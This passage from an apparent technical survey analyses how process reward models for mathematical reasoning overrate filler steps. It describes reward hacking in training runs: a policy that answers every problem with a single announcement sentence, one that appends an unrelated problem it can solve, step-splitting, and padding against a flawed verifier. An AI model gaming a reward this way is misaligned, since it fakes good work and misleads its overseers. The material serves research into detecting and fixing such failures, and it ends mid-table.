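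One of its examples includes the scores. The problem uses three invented units. Four daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the policy has to convert 42 baps into daps.

| Step, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 dap is 1.75 yaps | 0.21 |
| 1 yap is 0.6 baps | 0.32 |
| We can plug these values in | 0.31 |
| 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
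| And we're done! | 0.91 |
| And that is our final answer | 0.90 |

Four more steps of this kind follow, at 0.90 or 0.91, and then three blank ones at 0.64. "And we're done!" outscores every working step before the answer, but the prefixes differ, so this isn't an outrank result. Comparing each filler step with the step before it is fairer. "We can plug these values in" and "And we're done!" both score 0.01 lower, which is about right for a value scorer.

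The example also shows how much the aggregation rule matters with real scores. The mean of the first six steps is 0.54. Adding the next six raises the mean to 0.72 but cuts the product by almost half. Under the last-step rule, which this system used to compare finished solutions, the full run of filler lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.64, so the padding didn't help. The search probably kept adding filler because each step after the finished answer lowered the score very little. The answer was already correct, so this is a milder problem than filler that helps a wrong solution win.

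The PaLM 2 experiments also included a PRM trained on PRM800K, and even best-of-N could easily exploit it. The paper suggests this was because the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K differed from those of the PaLM 2 policy.

*Reward Under Attack* took search further by optimising the added text directly. It used gradients to look for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, where the last step's score is used for the whole solution, the tokens also raised the average score of eight other flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. These tokens were close to pure filler, mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

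The same method had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM (0.320 to 0.377) and lowered the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (0.287 to 0.245). With only eight test solutions, these small changes mean little. The Qwen scores may not have risen because a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, so extra text can't help unless it raises the score of the wrong step.

### A policy that stopped solving problems

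Reinforcement learning removes that protection, because the policy can learn to leave out the wrong step along with everything else. *Reward Under Attack* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using PRM scores as the only reward. GRPO samples several responses to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

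With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the minimum rule, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, and because it is the only step, its score is also the minimum. No real solution can get a higher reward. The last column of the aggregation table shows this case.

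GRPO also helps explain why a policy would stay in this state. Once every response to a problem is the same sentence, each reward equals the group average, so the reward no longer changes the policy.

The choice of problems made the collapse more likely. A policy of this size solves almost no AIME problems, so nearly every real attempt contains an error and should get a low minimum step score. On problems the policy could usually solve, real solutions would often score close to 1 too, so an announcement would have less of an advantage. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often such collapses happen, but it is good evidence that a solution can score highly however little it contains.

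The second run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and the last-step rule. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. This policy still wrote long solutions. The researchers reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the gain in reward came from style.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean PRM reward |
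|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The calculation assumes that rewording does not itself lower scores. In PRM-BiasBench, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If the same applied here, the share due to style would be 0.149/0.395, or 38%. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have shown how much rewording alone changes the scores. The gain that remained after rewording is not evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero, and the paper describes the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

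### Rewards that count steps

Training on a PRM can also work. In *ScalePRM*, training a 7-billion-parameter policy on the PRM's judgment of the whole solution raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. Training on the true answers gave 43.9%. The PRM in this run generated a rationale for each step, and a response received no reward unless it had the required format, with a single final answer.

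Without the format rule, the same approach failed badly because the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the response gives a wrong answer about a woman's walking speed, then correctly multiplies a matrix by a number, and gets the full reward of 1.0.

Problems also appeared when *ScalePRM* added step scores to the reward. One formula combined the share of steps marked correct with the overall verdict:

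$$R = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct and $y$ is 1 if the scorer accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. In the paper's example, a problem about number bases took 19 steps early in training (training step 80) and 39 steps later (training step 270). Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. Of the first 19 steps in the longer one, at least nine are restatements, announcements or truisms, such as "The notation 17_b represents a number in base b."

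Splitting steps raises the reward only slightly. If the scorer marks one step as wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises $k/n$ from 18/19 to 38/39 and the reward by 0.011. But GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. When all 16 sampled solutions get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in $k/n$, and the division magnifies these small differences. Of the four reward formulas the researchers compared, this one led to the lowest accuracy.

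Another formula, Selective Advantage, starts from the verdict on the whole solution, then cancels the reward for incorrect steps in successful solutions and the penalty for correct steps in failed ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. The paper attributes this to the scorer missing most of the errors in long solutions. The formula probably contributed too, because a filler step marked correct is rewarded if the solution succeeds and is not penalized if it fails.

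A third formula, Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. It divides each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution and compares the result with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one solution has a single correct step and another has four. The single step earns 1 and each of the four earns 0.25, so the average is 0.4. All four steps of the longer solution fall below that average, so this part of the reward discourages the solution even though it is fully correct. In the experiment, the policy ended up putting its entire solution into one step. In some *Stop Summation* runs, outputs also shrank to one step, or to replies such as "Thank you."

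The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that other studies of mathematical reasoning have found the same two patterns. Policies either add many correct but unnecessary steps or write extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

A reward for length can produce filler even without a learned scorer. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), the policy collected a length reward by filling its responses with line breaks or repeating identical steps. According to the paper, such failures usually begin early in training, and the policy never recovers from them.

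However, a reward that can be earned by padding doesn't always lead to padding. One of the rewards in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 grade-school problems, the trained policy wrote 6.1 lines on average. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 and 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% and 51%). The paper concludes that the policy wasn't simply adding empty lines. This is reasonable, but the test was easy to pass because the bonus doesn't grow after the third line, so a policy that normally writes six lines gains nothing by adding a seventh.

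### Training against a verifier with a known flaw

In all these runs, researchers could compare the reward with the accuracy of final answers but couldn't measure exactly how good the reasoning was. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task that makes this measurement possible. It uses access policies, programs that allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. A language model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

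The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. The program, which the paper calls an exact oracle, lists all minimal sufficient reasons for every decision.

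The true reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, with deductions for overlong text and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation cites eight features, three of which matter. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so the true reward is 2 × 0.375/1.375 = 0.55. The other five features act as filler because they are true of the request but don't help explain the decision.

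The researchers then built seven kinds of verifier, each with a deliberate flaw. The "sufficiency proxy" measures only how far the cited features guarantee the decision. Citing more features can never lower this score, and citing all of them always earns the maximum score. A recall-only verifier has a similar weakness because it ignores precision. An outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision. The others misread citations at random, confuse related features, use an outdated policy or rely on a language model to extract the citations.

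Before training, the researchers audited each verifier on prepared explanations, which ranged from faithful to citing every feature. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier gives the higher score to the explanation with the lower true reward, counting ties as one half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps on each verifier, while the oracle recorded the true reward. The model started at a true reward of 0.731. The table shows the first run for some of the verifiers.

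| Verifier | Selection error before training | True reward after training | Features cited, start → end | Words, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 71 → 51 |
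| Random errors, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 66 → 71 |
| Confused features | 0.030 | 0.844 | 6.2 → 4.2 | 61 → 45 |

Training succeeded as measured by the sufficiency proxy, which reached a final score of 0.940, but the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model cited more features but wrote fewer words, so a monitor that measured only length would have missed the padding. A second run ended at 0.639, with 8.6 features cited. However, length had little room to grow in this task because the prompt asked for two to four sentences and responses stopped at 220 tokens.

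The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. It did less damage than the sufficiency proxy because it soon stopped providing a training signal. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all responses in the group got the same reward, so the model didn't change.

Selection error alone therefore isn't enough to predict the loss in true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues multiply it by the share of training steps in which the model changes, and they treat verifiers that overrate explanations separately from those that underrate them. In the original runs, when this product was equal, the loss was 2.3 times as large with verifiers that overrate as with those that underrate. They fitted this relation after the runs, and it predicts only about half of the loss with the outcome-only verifier.

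Random errors could do as much harm as the sufficiency proxy, but the harm was easier to notice. With 30% errors, the verifier's training score ended at 0.456, below the true reward of 0.641. A run with that score would appear to a developer to be going badly, whereas a run with the sufficiency proxy would appear to be going very well.

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several technical variations. In all ten of these runs, training on the sufficiency proxy produced a lower true reward than training on the exact oracle, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. The number of cited features rose every time. Overrating again did more harm than underrating, by a factor of 3.2, but the size of that factor is very uncertain (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

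The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency proxy caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable parameters didn't explain the gap, but the model's starting ability seemed to matter. More initial training raised the weaker model's true reward after training on the exact oracle from 0.672 to 0.764, and the loss from the proxy grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A weak policy may be unable to find the flaw, so a run with a small model could make a verifier look safer than it is.

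Padding can also survive a change of task and hide in a combined metric. On real access policies that the model had never seen, the one trained on the sufficiency proxy had the highest F1 score of all six versions, 0.779. It got there by citing nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. (The F1 intervals all overlap, so its lead may be chance.)

This study tests hand-built verifiers on explanations of access decisions, so it provides little direct evidence about learned PRMs for mathematics. The closest component to a learned PRM was the language model that extracted citations, which had a selection error of 0.090 and did no measurable harm in a single run. However, the sufficiency proxy, like PRMs that judge only correctness, does not penalize useless content. An outrank rate might therefore predict damage from training, as selection error did here, but testing this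 would need a separate experiment.

### Signs to watch during training

**Step count** can rise or fall, so a developer should track its whole distribution and look for very short solutions as well as long ones. Using a fixed set of problems helps, because harder problems need more steps. It is also useful to track word count, but it is a poor substitute for step count, as the sufficiency proxy showed.

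**The share of filler** is a more direct measure. A judge model can label the steps in, say, 50 solutions at each checkpoint. In the five Qwen3.5 models tested by Liu and colleagues, 7% to 12% of steps were redundant, which gives a rough baseline. Deleting the filler steps and scoring the solution again shows whether they contribute to the reward. In the example at the start of this section, deleting them would lower the mean from 0.86 to 0.73 and leave the minimum unchanged. The share of lines with arithmetic is a simpler check that needs no judge, but it would miss filler that repeats earlier calculations.

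Reward and accuracy should rise together, but they can diverge as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect a learned reward to track quality early in training and become unreliable once the policy writes text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an example in which a model learned to write critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its responses became very long and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

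Accuracy can track a decline in a policy's reasoning only if the policy can solve some of the test problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on AIME problems started and stayed near zero, so it couldn't show when the reasoning got worse. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a serious decline would be noticeable but a slow one between neighbouring checkpoints would not.

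**The score after rewording** shows how far the reward depends on style. The developer should reword solutions from both the original and the trained policy, and subtract any drop in score that affects both. This test can miss filler completely, because an announcement is still filler after it is reworded. The policy that wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" might well have kept its reward of 1.0. Its step count and accuracy would have revealed the problem within the first 100 training steps.

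## Changing the scorer: training data, objective and architecture

Retraining the scorer is the most direct way to stop it from ranking filler above substantive steps. Researchers have tried correcting scores for length, training on comparisons between steps, scoring progress instead of correctness, and reading a model's internal activity instead of its text. No study appears to have tested any of these fixes by comparing filler and substantive steps that follow the same prefix. Researchers have instead measured accuracy, solution length and error detection, so readers usually have to infer the effect on such a pair from the method's formula.

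### Removing length from the score

*CoLD* subtracts an estimate of the part of a score that is due to length. The corrected score of a step is

$$r^* = r \cdot \sigma(b) - c \cdot \sigma(b) - \alpha \ell,$$

where $r$ is the PRM's own score, $\ell$ is the step's length in tokens, $b$ is the output of a second model called the bias estimator, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the correction.

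**The length penalty** is the last term. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.0001, so 100 extra tokens cost a step 0.01.

**The bias estimator** is a language model with half a billion parameters, meant to detect wordiness that a token count misses, such as redundant phrasing. Training rewards outputs that correlate with step length. To keep the model from judging content, the researchers shift each token's vocabulary ID by up to five, which garbles the words but keeps the length. Without this noise, accuracy on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

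**Joint training** updates the PRM and the estimator together. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r \rho_r^2 - \lambda_b \rho_b^2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between the correctness labels and a prediction based on $r \cdot \sigma(b)$, and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_b$ are the correlations of the PRM's score and the estimator's output with length. The PRM therefore learns to ignore length while the estimator learns to follow it. A cheaper version leaves the PRM as it is and trains only the estimator, which took about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

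The formula for the corrected score doesn't by itself guarantee that wordy steps score lower. Its first two terms equal $\sigma(b)(r - c)$. With $c = 1.1$, which worked well across policies, $r - c$ is always negative, so a larger $b$ lowers the score. But the best $c$ for MetaMath-Mistral-7B was 0.7, and with that value a larger $b$ raises the score of a step with $r = 0.95$. The loss also squares $\rho_b$, so it would be just as low if $b$ fell with length.

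The table shows best-of-16 results for a PRM trained on PRM800K, before and after the full correction. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school problems.

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 44.8% → 49.2% | 555.7 → 313.2 | 71.0% → 73.8% | 324.6 → 202.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0% → 37.2% | 555.2 → 376.3 | 59.5% → 61.4% | 335.5 → 238.6 |
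| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% → 31.4% | 411.1 → 309.2 | 59.1% → 60.3% | 287.9 → 243.3 |

On MATH500, the gain is 22 problems for Llama and one for MetaMath. The drop in length is large everywhere, but a scorer could achieve much of it by picking the originals instead of their lengthened copies among the candidates, without solving any more problems.

Accuracy and length also improved for partly different reasons. For Llama on MATH500, joint training without the length penalty raised accuracy to 48.2% but reduced the average length only to 494.9. Adding the penalty cut the length to 313.2 and raised accuracy by one more point. The paper concludes that a penalty on its own can lower accuracy, but this seems to rest on a misprint. One table gives an accuracy of 43.2% for the penalty alone, while another gives 44.8%, the same as with no correction. Only 44.8% fits the printed average.

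The lightweight version had mixed results on other scorers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's choices among Llama's MATH500 solutions from 45.0% to 49.0%, but lowered the accuracy of EurusPRM-Stage1's choices among MetaMath's solutions to the same problems from 43.2% to 42.0%. The full correction doesn't seem to harm error detection. The corrected PRM had an average F1 of 60.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a similar PRM trained on the same human labels.

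For filler, the main limitation follows from the formula. If a filler step and a substantive step have the same length and the same $b$, then

$$r^*_{\text{sub}} - r^*_{\text{fill}} = \sigma(b)\,(r_{\text{sub}} - r_{\text{fill}}),$$

so the correction can't change which one ranks first. Only the retrained PRM could do that, and nothing in its labels marks filler as worse.

The length penalty can even make short filler outscore a correct step. Suppose the half-perimeter step has 20 tokens and scores 0.960, and "Let's solve this step by step" has 8 tokens and scores 0.950. With $\alpha = 0.001$ per token, the penalty lowers the scores to 0.940 and 0.942, so the filler now scores higher. A developer who tuned $\alpha$ for accuracy might well choose this value, because MetaMath's accuracy on MATH500 was 38.8% with it and 37.2% with 0.0001.

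Stronger penalties lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 42.4% for Llama and 31.2% for MetaMath at $\alpha = 0.01$, and to 38.8% and 25.0% at 0.1. Some steps have to be long, such as a proof by cases or a substitution into a long formula, and a token count can't distinguish them from padding. *CoLD* scores a solution by its lowest step score, so a strong penalty falls mainly on the longest step. A policy trained on such a score could avoid much of the penalty by splitting long steps into shorter ones.

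It would therefore be wrong to treat a shorter selection as evidence that a scorer recognises filler.

### Training on pairs of steps

A pairwise loss can teach the order of two steps directly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* trains on a correct step $s^+$ and a worse step $s^-$ after the same prefix $p$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, s^+) - r(p, s^-)\big).$$

(The paper calls its method PRISM, but it is unrelated to the prompted scorer of the same name that marks steps +1, 0 or −1.)

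PRM800K, one of two sources for the pairs, provides about 26,000 of them through its positive, neutral and negative labels. The paper doesn't specify how the neutral steps were used. If some were paired with positive steps, part of the training data already compared something like filler with substantive steps.

The second source uses a later step from the same solution as the worse step in each pair. At the start of the rectangle problem, for example, "The area is 8 × 5 = 40 cm²" would rank below the half-perimeter step because, although true, it comes before the solution has found the width. Adding these pairs expands the set to about 220,000 without new labels, and it trains the scorer to account for whether a step belongs at that point in the solution.

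This second source can teach the scorer to prefer filler. For example, a solution might open with "Let's solve this step by step" and continue with the half-perimeter step. If the announcement may serve as the correct step, the half-perimeter step becomes the loser because it comes later, and the scorer would learn to rank filler above it after the same prefix. Removing filler from the winning side would prevent this.

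Training proceeds from easy pairs to hard ones. The researchers measure a pair's difficulty by the scorer's current margin, $r(p, s^+) - r(p, s^-)$, and discard pairs with a negative margin as too hard to learn from reliably. The training sets contained 12,000 and 132,000 pairs, probably because of this filter.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *OC-PRM*, describe an earlier version of the method that also turns existing labels into comparisons, adds negatives and follows a simple curriculum. Both versions focus on false positives because of a result about best-of-N. Suppose a scorer accepts every right solution and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, and the system picks among the accepted solutions at random. If a share $q$ of the policy's solutions are right, accuracy can't exceed

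$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,a},$$

however many solutions the policy writes. With half of the solutions right, the limit is 59% for $a = 0.69$ and 68% for $a = 0.47$. Rejecting some right solutions only means that the system needs more samples.

The Qwen scorer's false positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The extra data alone can't account for this drop, because ordinary cross-entropy training on the expanded data lowered the rate only to 67.0%. But the scorer also rejected more correct steps (12.7%, up from 4.3%). F1 on ProcessBench hardly changed for grade-school problems (81.8 to 82.4 after three rounds of training) and fell slightly for Olympiad problems (66.7 to 64.8).

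The new scorer also worked better as a reward on GSM8K, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with it reached 42.5%, compared with 31.2% with the original scorer. Differences on the other benchmarks were small, and on two of them the original scorer gave better results.

The nearest evidence on filler comes from two PRMBench categories. Performance on redundant steps improved only slightly, while performance on circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0. Circular reasoning also repeats what the solution already established, so the method may help with some kinds of repetition. Neither result measures how a scorer ranks a useless step against a useful one.

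### Filler as the losing step

The same loss could target filler directly. This is a proposal, not a tested method. For a substantive step, a filler step and a wrong step after the same prefix, let $z_s$, $z_f$ and $z_w$ be the scorer's logits. The loss would be

$$L = -\log \sigma(z_s - z_f) - \log \sigma(z_f - z_w).$$

The first term trains the scorer to rate the substantive step above the filler. The second trains it to rate the filler above the wrong step, so that it doesn't learn to penalize harmless remarks as mistakes.

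The formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses scores between 0 and 1, which change very little near the top of the range as the logit rises. Using logits instead gives a larger gradient there. Suppose the filler scores 0.99 and the substantive step 0.95. The gradient that raises the substantive step's logit is about 0.024 with scores and 0.84 with logits, which is 35 times as large.

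The filter for hard pairs would also have to be removed, or at least relaxed, because it discards every pair in which the worse step currently scores higher. For filler, those are the pairs that training should fix.

PRM800K could supply some pairs of positive and neutral steps, because raters often judged several candidates for the same position. Some of its neutral steps make progress, though, so a second check should remove those. The two steps in each pair should also match in length. Otherwise the scorer might learn that short steps are bad, which would lower the outrank rate for announcements without teaching it anything about content. Leaving one type of filler out of training and then testing on it would show whether the scorer has learned more than stock phrases.

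### Scoring progress

With the progress labels of Setlur and colleagues, a step that changes nothing should get zero. This seems to solve the problem, but for two steps after the same prefix the starting value cancels:

$$A(p, s) - A(p, f) = \big(Q(p,s) - V(p)\big) - \big(Q(p,f) - V(p)\big) = Q(p,s) - Q(p,f).$$

Progress labels therefore rank every matched pair in the same order as value labels from the same prover. If the prover does slightly worse than average after a correct step, that step gets a negative label and still ranks below filler. A scorer trained on progress labels might learn the order more easily because it doesn't have to predict how hard each problem is, but this would need to be tested.

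The real advantage appears when a system compares steps after different prefixes or adds up rewards over a solution. Over $K$ steps, exact progress labels add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} A(p_i, s_i) = Q(p_K, s_K) - V(p_1).$$

The total score depends only on where the solution starts and ends, so extra filler adds nothing to it. Value labels, in contrast, add to the total at every step. If the prover succeeds 90% of the time from any point, each filler step adds 0.9.

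Setlur and colleagues saw this happen. Their reward for a step combines the policy's own chance of success with the prover's progress, $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mu$ the prover. When they replaced the progress term with the prover's chance of success, $Q^{\mu}$, the policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Similar failures appeared in several training runs. The paper prints four of these answers, and three are wrong. This observation is the best evidence here that changing the training target affects filler, but the paper gives no count of filler under either reward.

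The terms in the sum cancel exactly only if the labels are exact. A trained scorer that predicts progress directly makes a separate error on each step. If it overrates each announcement by 0.01, then 50 announcements inflate the total by 0.5.

The choice of prover determines how much higher a useful step scores than filler. A best-of-K prover, for example, runs the policy K times and succeeds if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^K$. The table shows the progress label of a useful step in two invented cases. Filler that leaves $q$ unchanged gets zero in every column.

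| Policy's chance before → after the step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| 0.50 → 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

A stronger prover helps on the hard problem, where single attempts rarely succeed. On the easier problem, it succeeds with or without the useful step, so that step gets the same label as filler. A very weak prover fails either way, so it also gives them the same label. In both cases, noise from a small number of rollouts can determine which step scores higher.

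With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, search was more accurate with K = 4 than with 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave higher accuracy than one the same size as the policy. Beam search with the trained scorers was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was over 7 points higher with the combined reward than with outcome rewards alone.

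### Comparing whole prefixes

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, ask how much the text so far helps compared with starting from scratch. For a student model $m$, the gain of a prefix is

$$g_m(x, p) = q_m(x, p) - q_m(x, \varnothing),$$

where $q_m$ is the student's success rate with the prefix or without it. Six small students each complete a prefix eight times. The researchers standardise the gains for each student, average them and train a scorer, the Prefix Utility Model, on about 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem.

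Both prefixes belong to the same problem, so the success rate from scratch cancels here as well. The labels in effect compare the two prefixes by their success rates averaged across students. The method differs from the others in how it builds the pairs.

Some pairs consist of two prefixes of the same solution, cut at neighbouring points such as 20% and 35% of its length. If the text between the cuts is filler, both prefixes should help equally. The method can label such a pair a tie, with a training target of 0.5, which teaches the scorer to give both prefixes the same score. Other pairs consist of prefixes from different solutions, with prefix lengths that differ by at most 5%. A prefix full of filler should rank below one full of useful steps, and because the lengths nearly match, the scorer can't succeed by rewarding length.

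Noise limits how well this works. With 48 rollouts per prefix and a success rate near one half, the estimated difference in success rate between two prefixes has a standard error of about 0.10. Useful steps often change the success rate by less than that. With a wide margin for ties, the method will treat some useful steps like filler, and with a narrow one, it will prefer some filler by chance. Weak students can also benefit from a restatement that a stronger policy doesn't need. In one test, giving more weight to strong students produced a scorer that worked better for a strong policy, and the reverse held for a weaker policy.

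Zhou and colleagues ran beam search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500. As the search budget grew from 4 to 100 candidates, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 73.6% with their scorer but fell from 43.2% to 23.0% with a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels. The drop suggests that larger searches exploited more of the PRM's errors.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on process rewards alone. Its average accuracy across several benchmarks was 57.2% with the Prefix Utility Model, 47.9% with the PRM and 48.8% with a scorer trained on value labels. With the PRM and the value-label scorer, responses grew longer and received high process scores while accuracy fell.

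The PRM was at a disadvantage because its reward for each step was the score minus 0.5, so an announcement with a score of 0.99 earned +0.49. But the value scorer's reward was the difference in value between neighbouring prefixes, the same form as for the Prefix Utility Model, and that run collapsed too. Taking differences removes the reward for merely adding a step, but it can't help if the scorer gives longer solutions a higher final value.

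Zhou and colleagues also print solutions that the scorers chose during search. For a problem about teacups, their scorer picked a correct 195-token solution, while the PRM picked a correct 478-token one that repeated the answer and then restarted the problem. These examples are hand-picked, and the training cuts rarely isolate a single step, so the scorer's outrank rate remains unknown.

### Labels from answer probabilities

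Rollouts are expensive, so Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use a language model's probabilities instead. They measure how far a step shifts the model towards the right answer $a$ and away from $M$ wrong answers $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_M$:

$$c_i = \log \frac{P(a \mid x, s_i)}{P(a \mid x)} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \frac{P(\tilde a_j \mid x, s_i)}{P(\tilde a_j \mid x)}.$$

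Suppose the half-perimeter step raises the probability of the correct answer, 40, from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers the probability of one wrong answer, 104, from 0.20 to 0.10. The step's label before scaling is log(1.2) + log(2) = 0.88. An announcement that changes neither probability gets a label of zero.

A remark like "Now we can give the answer" may make every number more likely, and subtracting the change in likelihood for wrong answers removes this effect. In an ablation, labels that used only the right answer produced a scorer with an AUROC of 0.419 for separating correct steps from wrong ones, worse than chance. Labels that used both right and wrong answers gave 0.765.

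The method then rescales the labels around the median step, so a label of zero doesn't stay at zero. If most steps help, filler ends up below 0.5, which is sensible as long as wrong steps end up even lower.

The method may reward repetition. The printed formula conditions on the problem and the current step but not on earlier steps, so taken literally, it gives a repeated half-perimeter step the same credit as the first one. If the model is also given the earlier steps, the repetition should earn about zero. Anyone reusing the method should check the code to see which inputs the model gets.

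A strong labelling model causes the same problem as a strong prover. If it assigns the answer a probability near 1 from the start, useful steps barely change that probability. Labels for early steps are noisy because the model is still far from the answer, so the best-performing variant uses a Monte Carlo label for the first step. But many first steps are only announcements, and Monte Carlo labels with eight rollouts often can't distinguish these from useful first steps.

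Lee and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The table shows its results on PRMBench.

| Labels | Overall | Redundant steps | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 38.8 | 37.6 | 44.2 |
| Value plus progress | 49.6 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Contrastive | 58.8 | 50.2 | 54.9 |
| Contrastive, Monte Carlo for the first step | 60.7 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

The contrastive labels took 16% of the time needed for Monte Carlo labels and gave much better results. The redundancy score improved by almost 14 points to 51.3, which is still poor and about the same as the original Qwen scorer's 49.1. So labels that should be near zero for filler did not produce a scorer that reliably flags it. The comparison with progress labels is also a weak test of the idea behind them, because the prover made only four rollouts. Near a success rate of one half, a progress label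 from so few rollouts has a standard error of 0.35.

### Reading the model's internals, or asking a different question

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a reward model that takes the policy's hidden states and attention maps (the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) as input. It groups tokens into a small number of learned concepts, builds a graph of the attention between those concepts and computes a score from the graph.

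Internal signals such as attention could reveal filler, since the policy may not be using a sentence that later steps barely attend to. But those later steps don't exist yet when a search has to choose between two candidates. The attention-based model avoids this problem by scoring only complete solutions, so despite its name it isn't a PRM in the usual sense and has no outrank rate.

One training loss compares solutions with right and wrong final answers, and a second trains the scorer to rate real attention maps above scrambled ones. Neither loss includes a term for filler. Among wrong solutions, the scores still correlated with another model's ratings for lack of repetition (0.50 for one policy and 0.42 for the other). Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.08 and −0.03).

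When Han and colleagues added the score to several reinforcement learning methods, its effect on response length was inconsistent. The median response became 17% shorter in one case and 22% longer in another, while accuracy generally improved a little. The correlations justify investigating the method further as a way to reduce filler, but not yet adopting it.

DM-PRM keeps the text but changes what the scorer is asked, using a general language model to answer one question about each step. Agents trained on the answers reportedly dropped idle actions. This is encouraging because idle actions are similar to filler, but it doesn't show how the scorer would rank an idle action against a useful one. The wording of the question matters a great deal. A model can easily answer yes to "Is this step correct?" for any announcement, whereas "Which new fact does this step establish?" gives it a reason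 to score the announcement lower.

### The fixes side by side

| Fix | Cause addressed | Evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correction (*CoLD*) | Scores that rise with length | MATH500 accuracy up by 0.2 to 4.4 points; shorter choices | Short filler; pairs of equal length |
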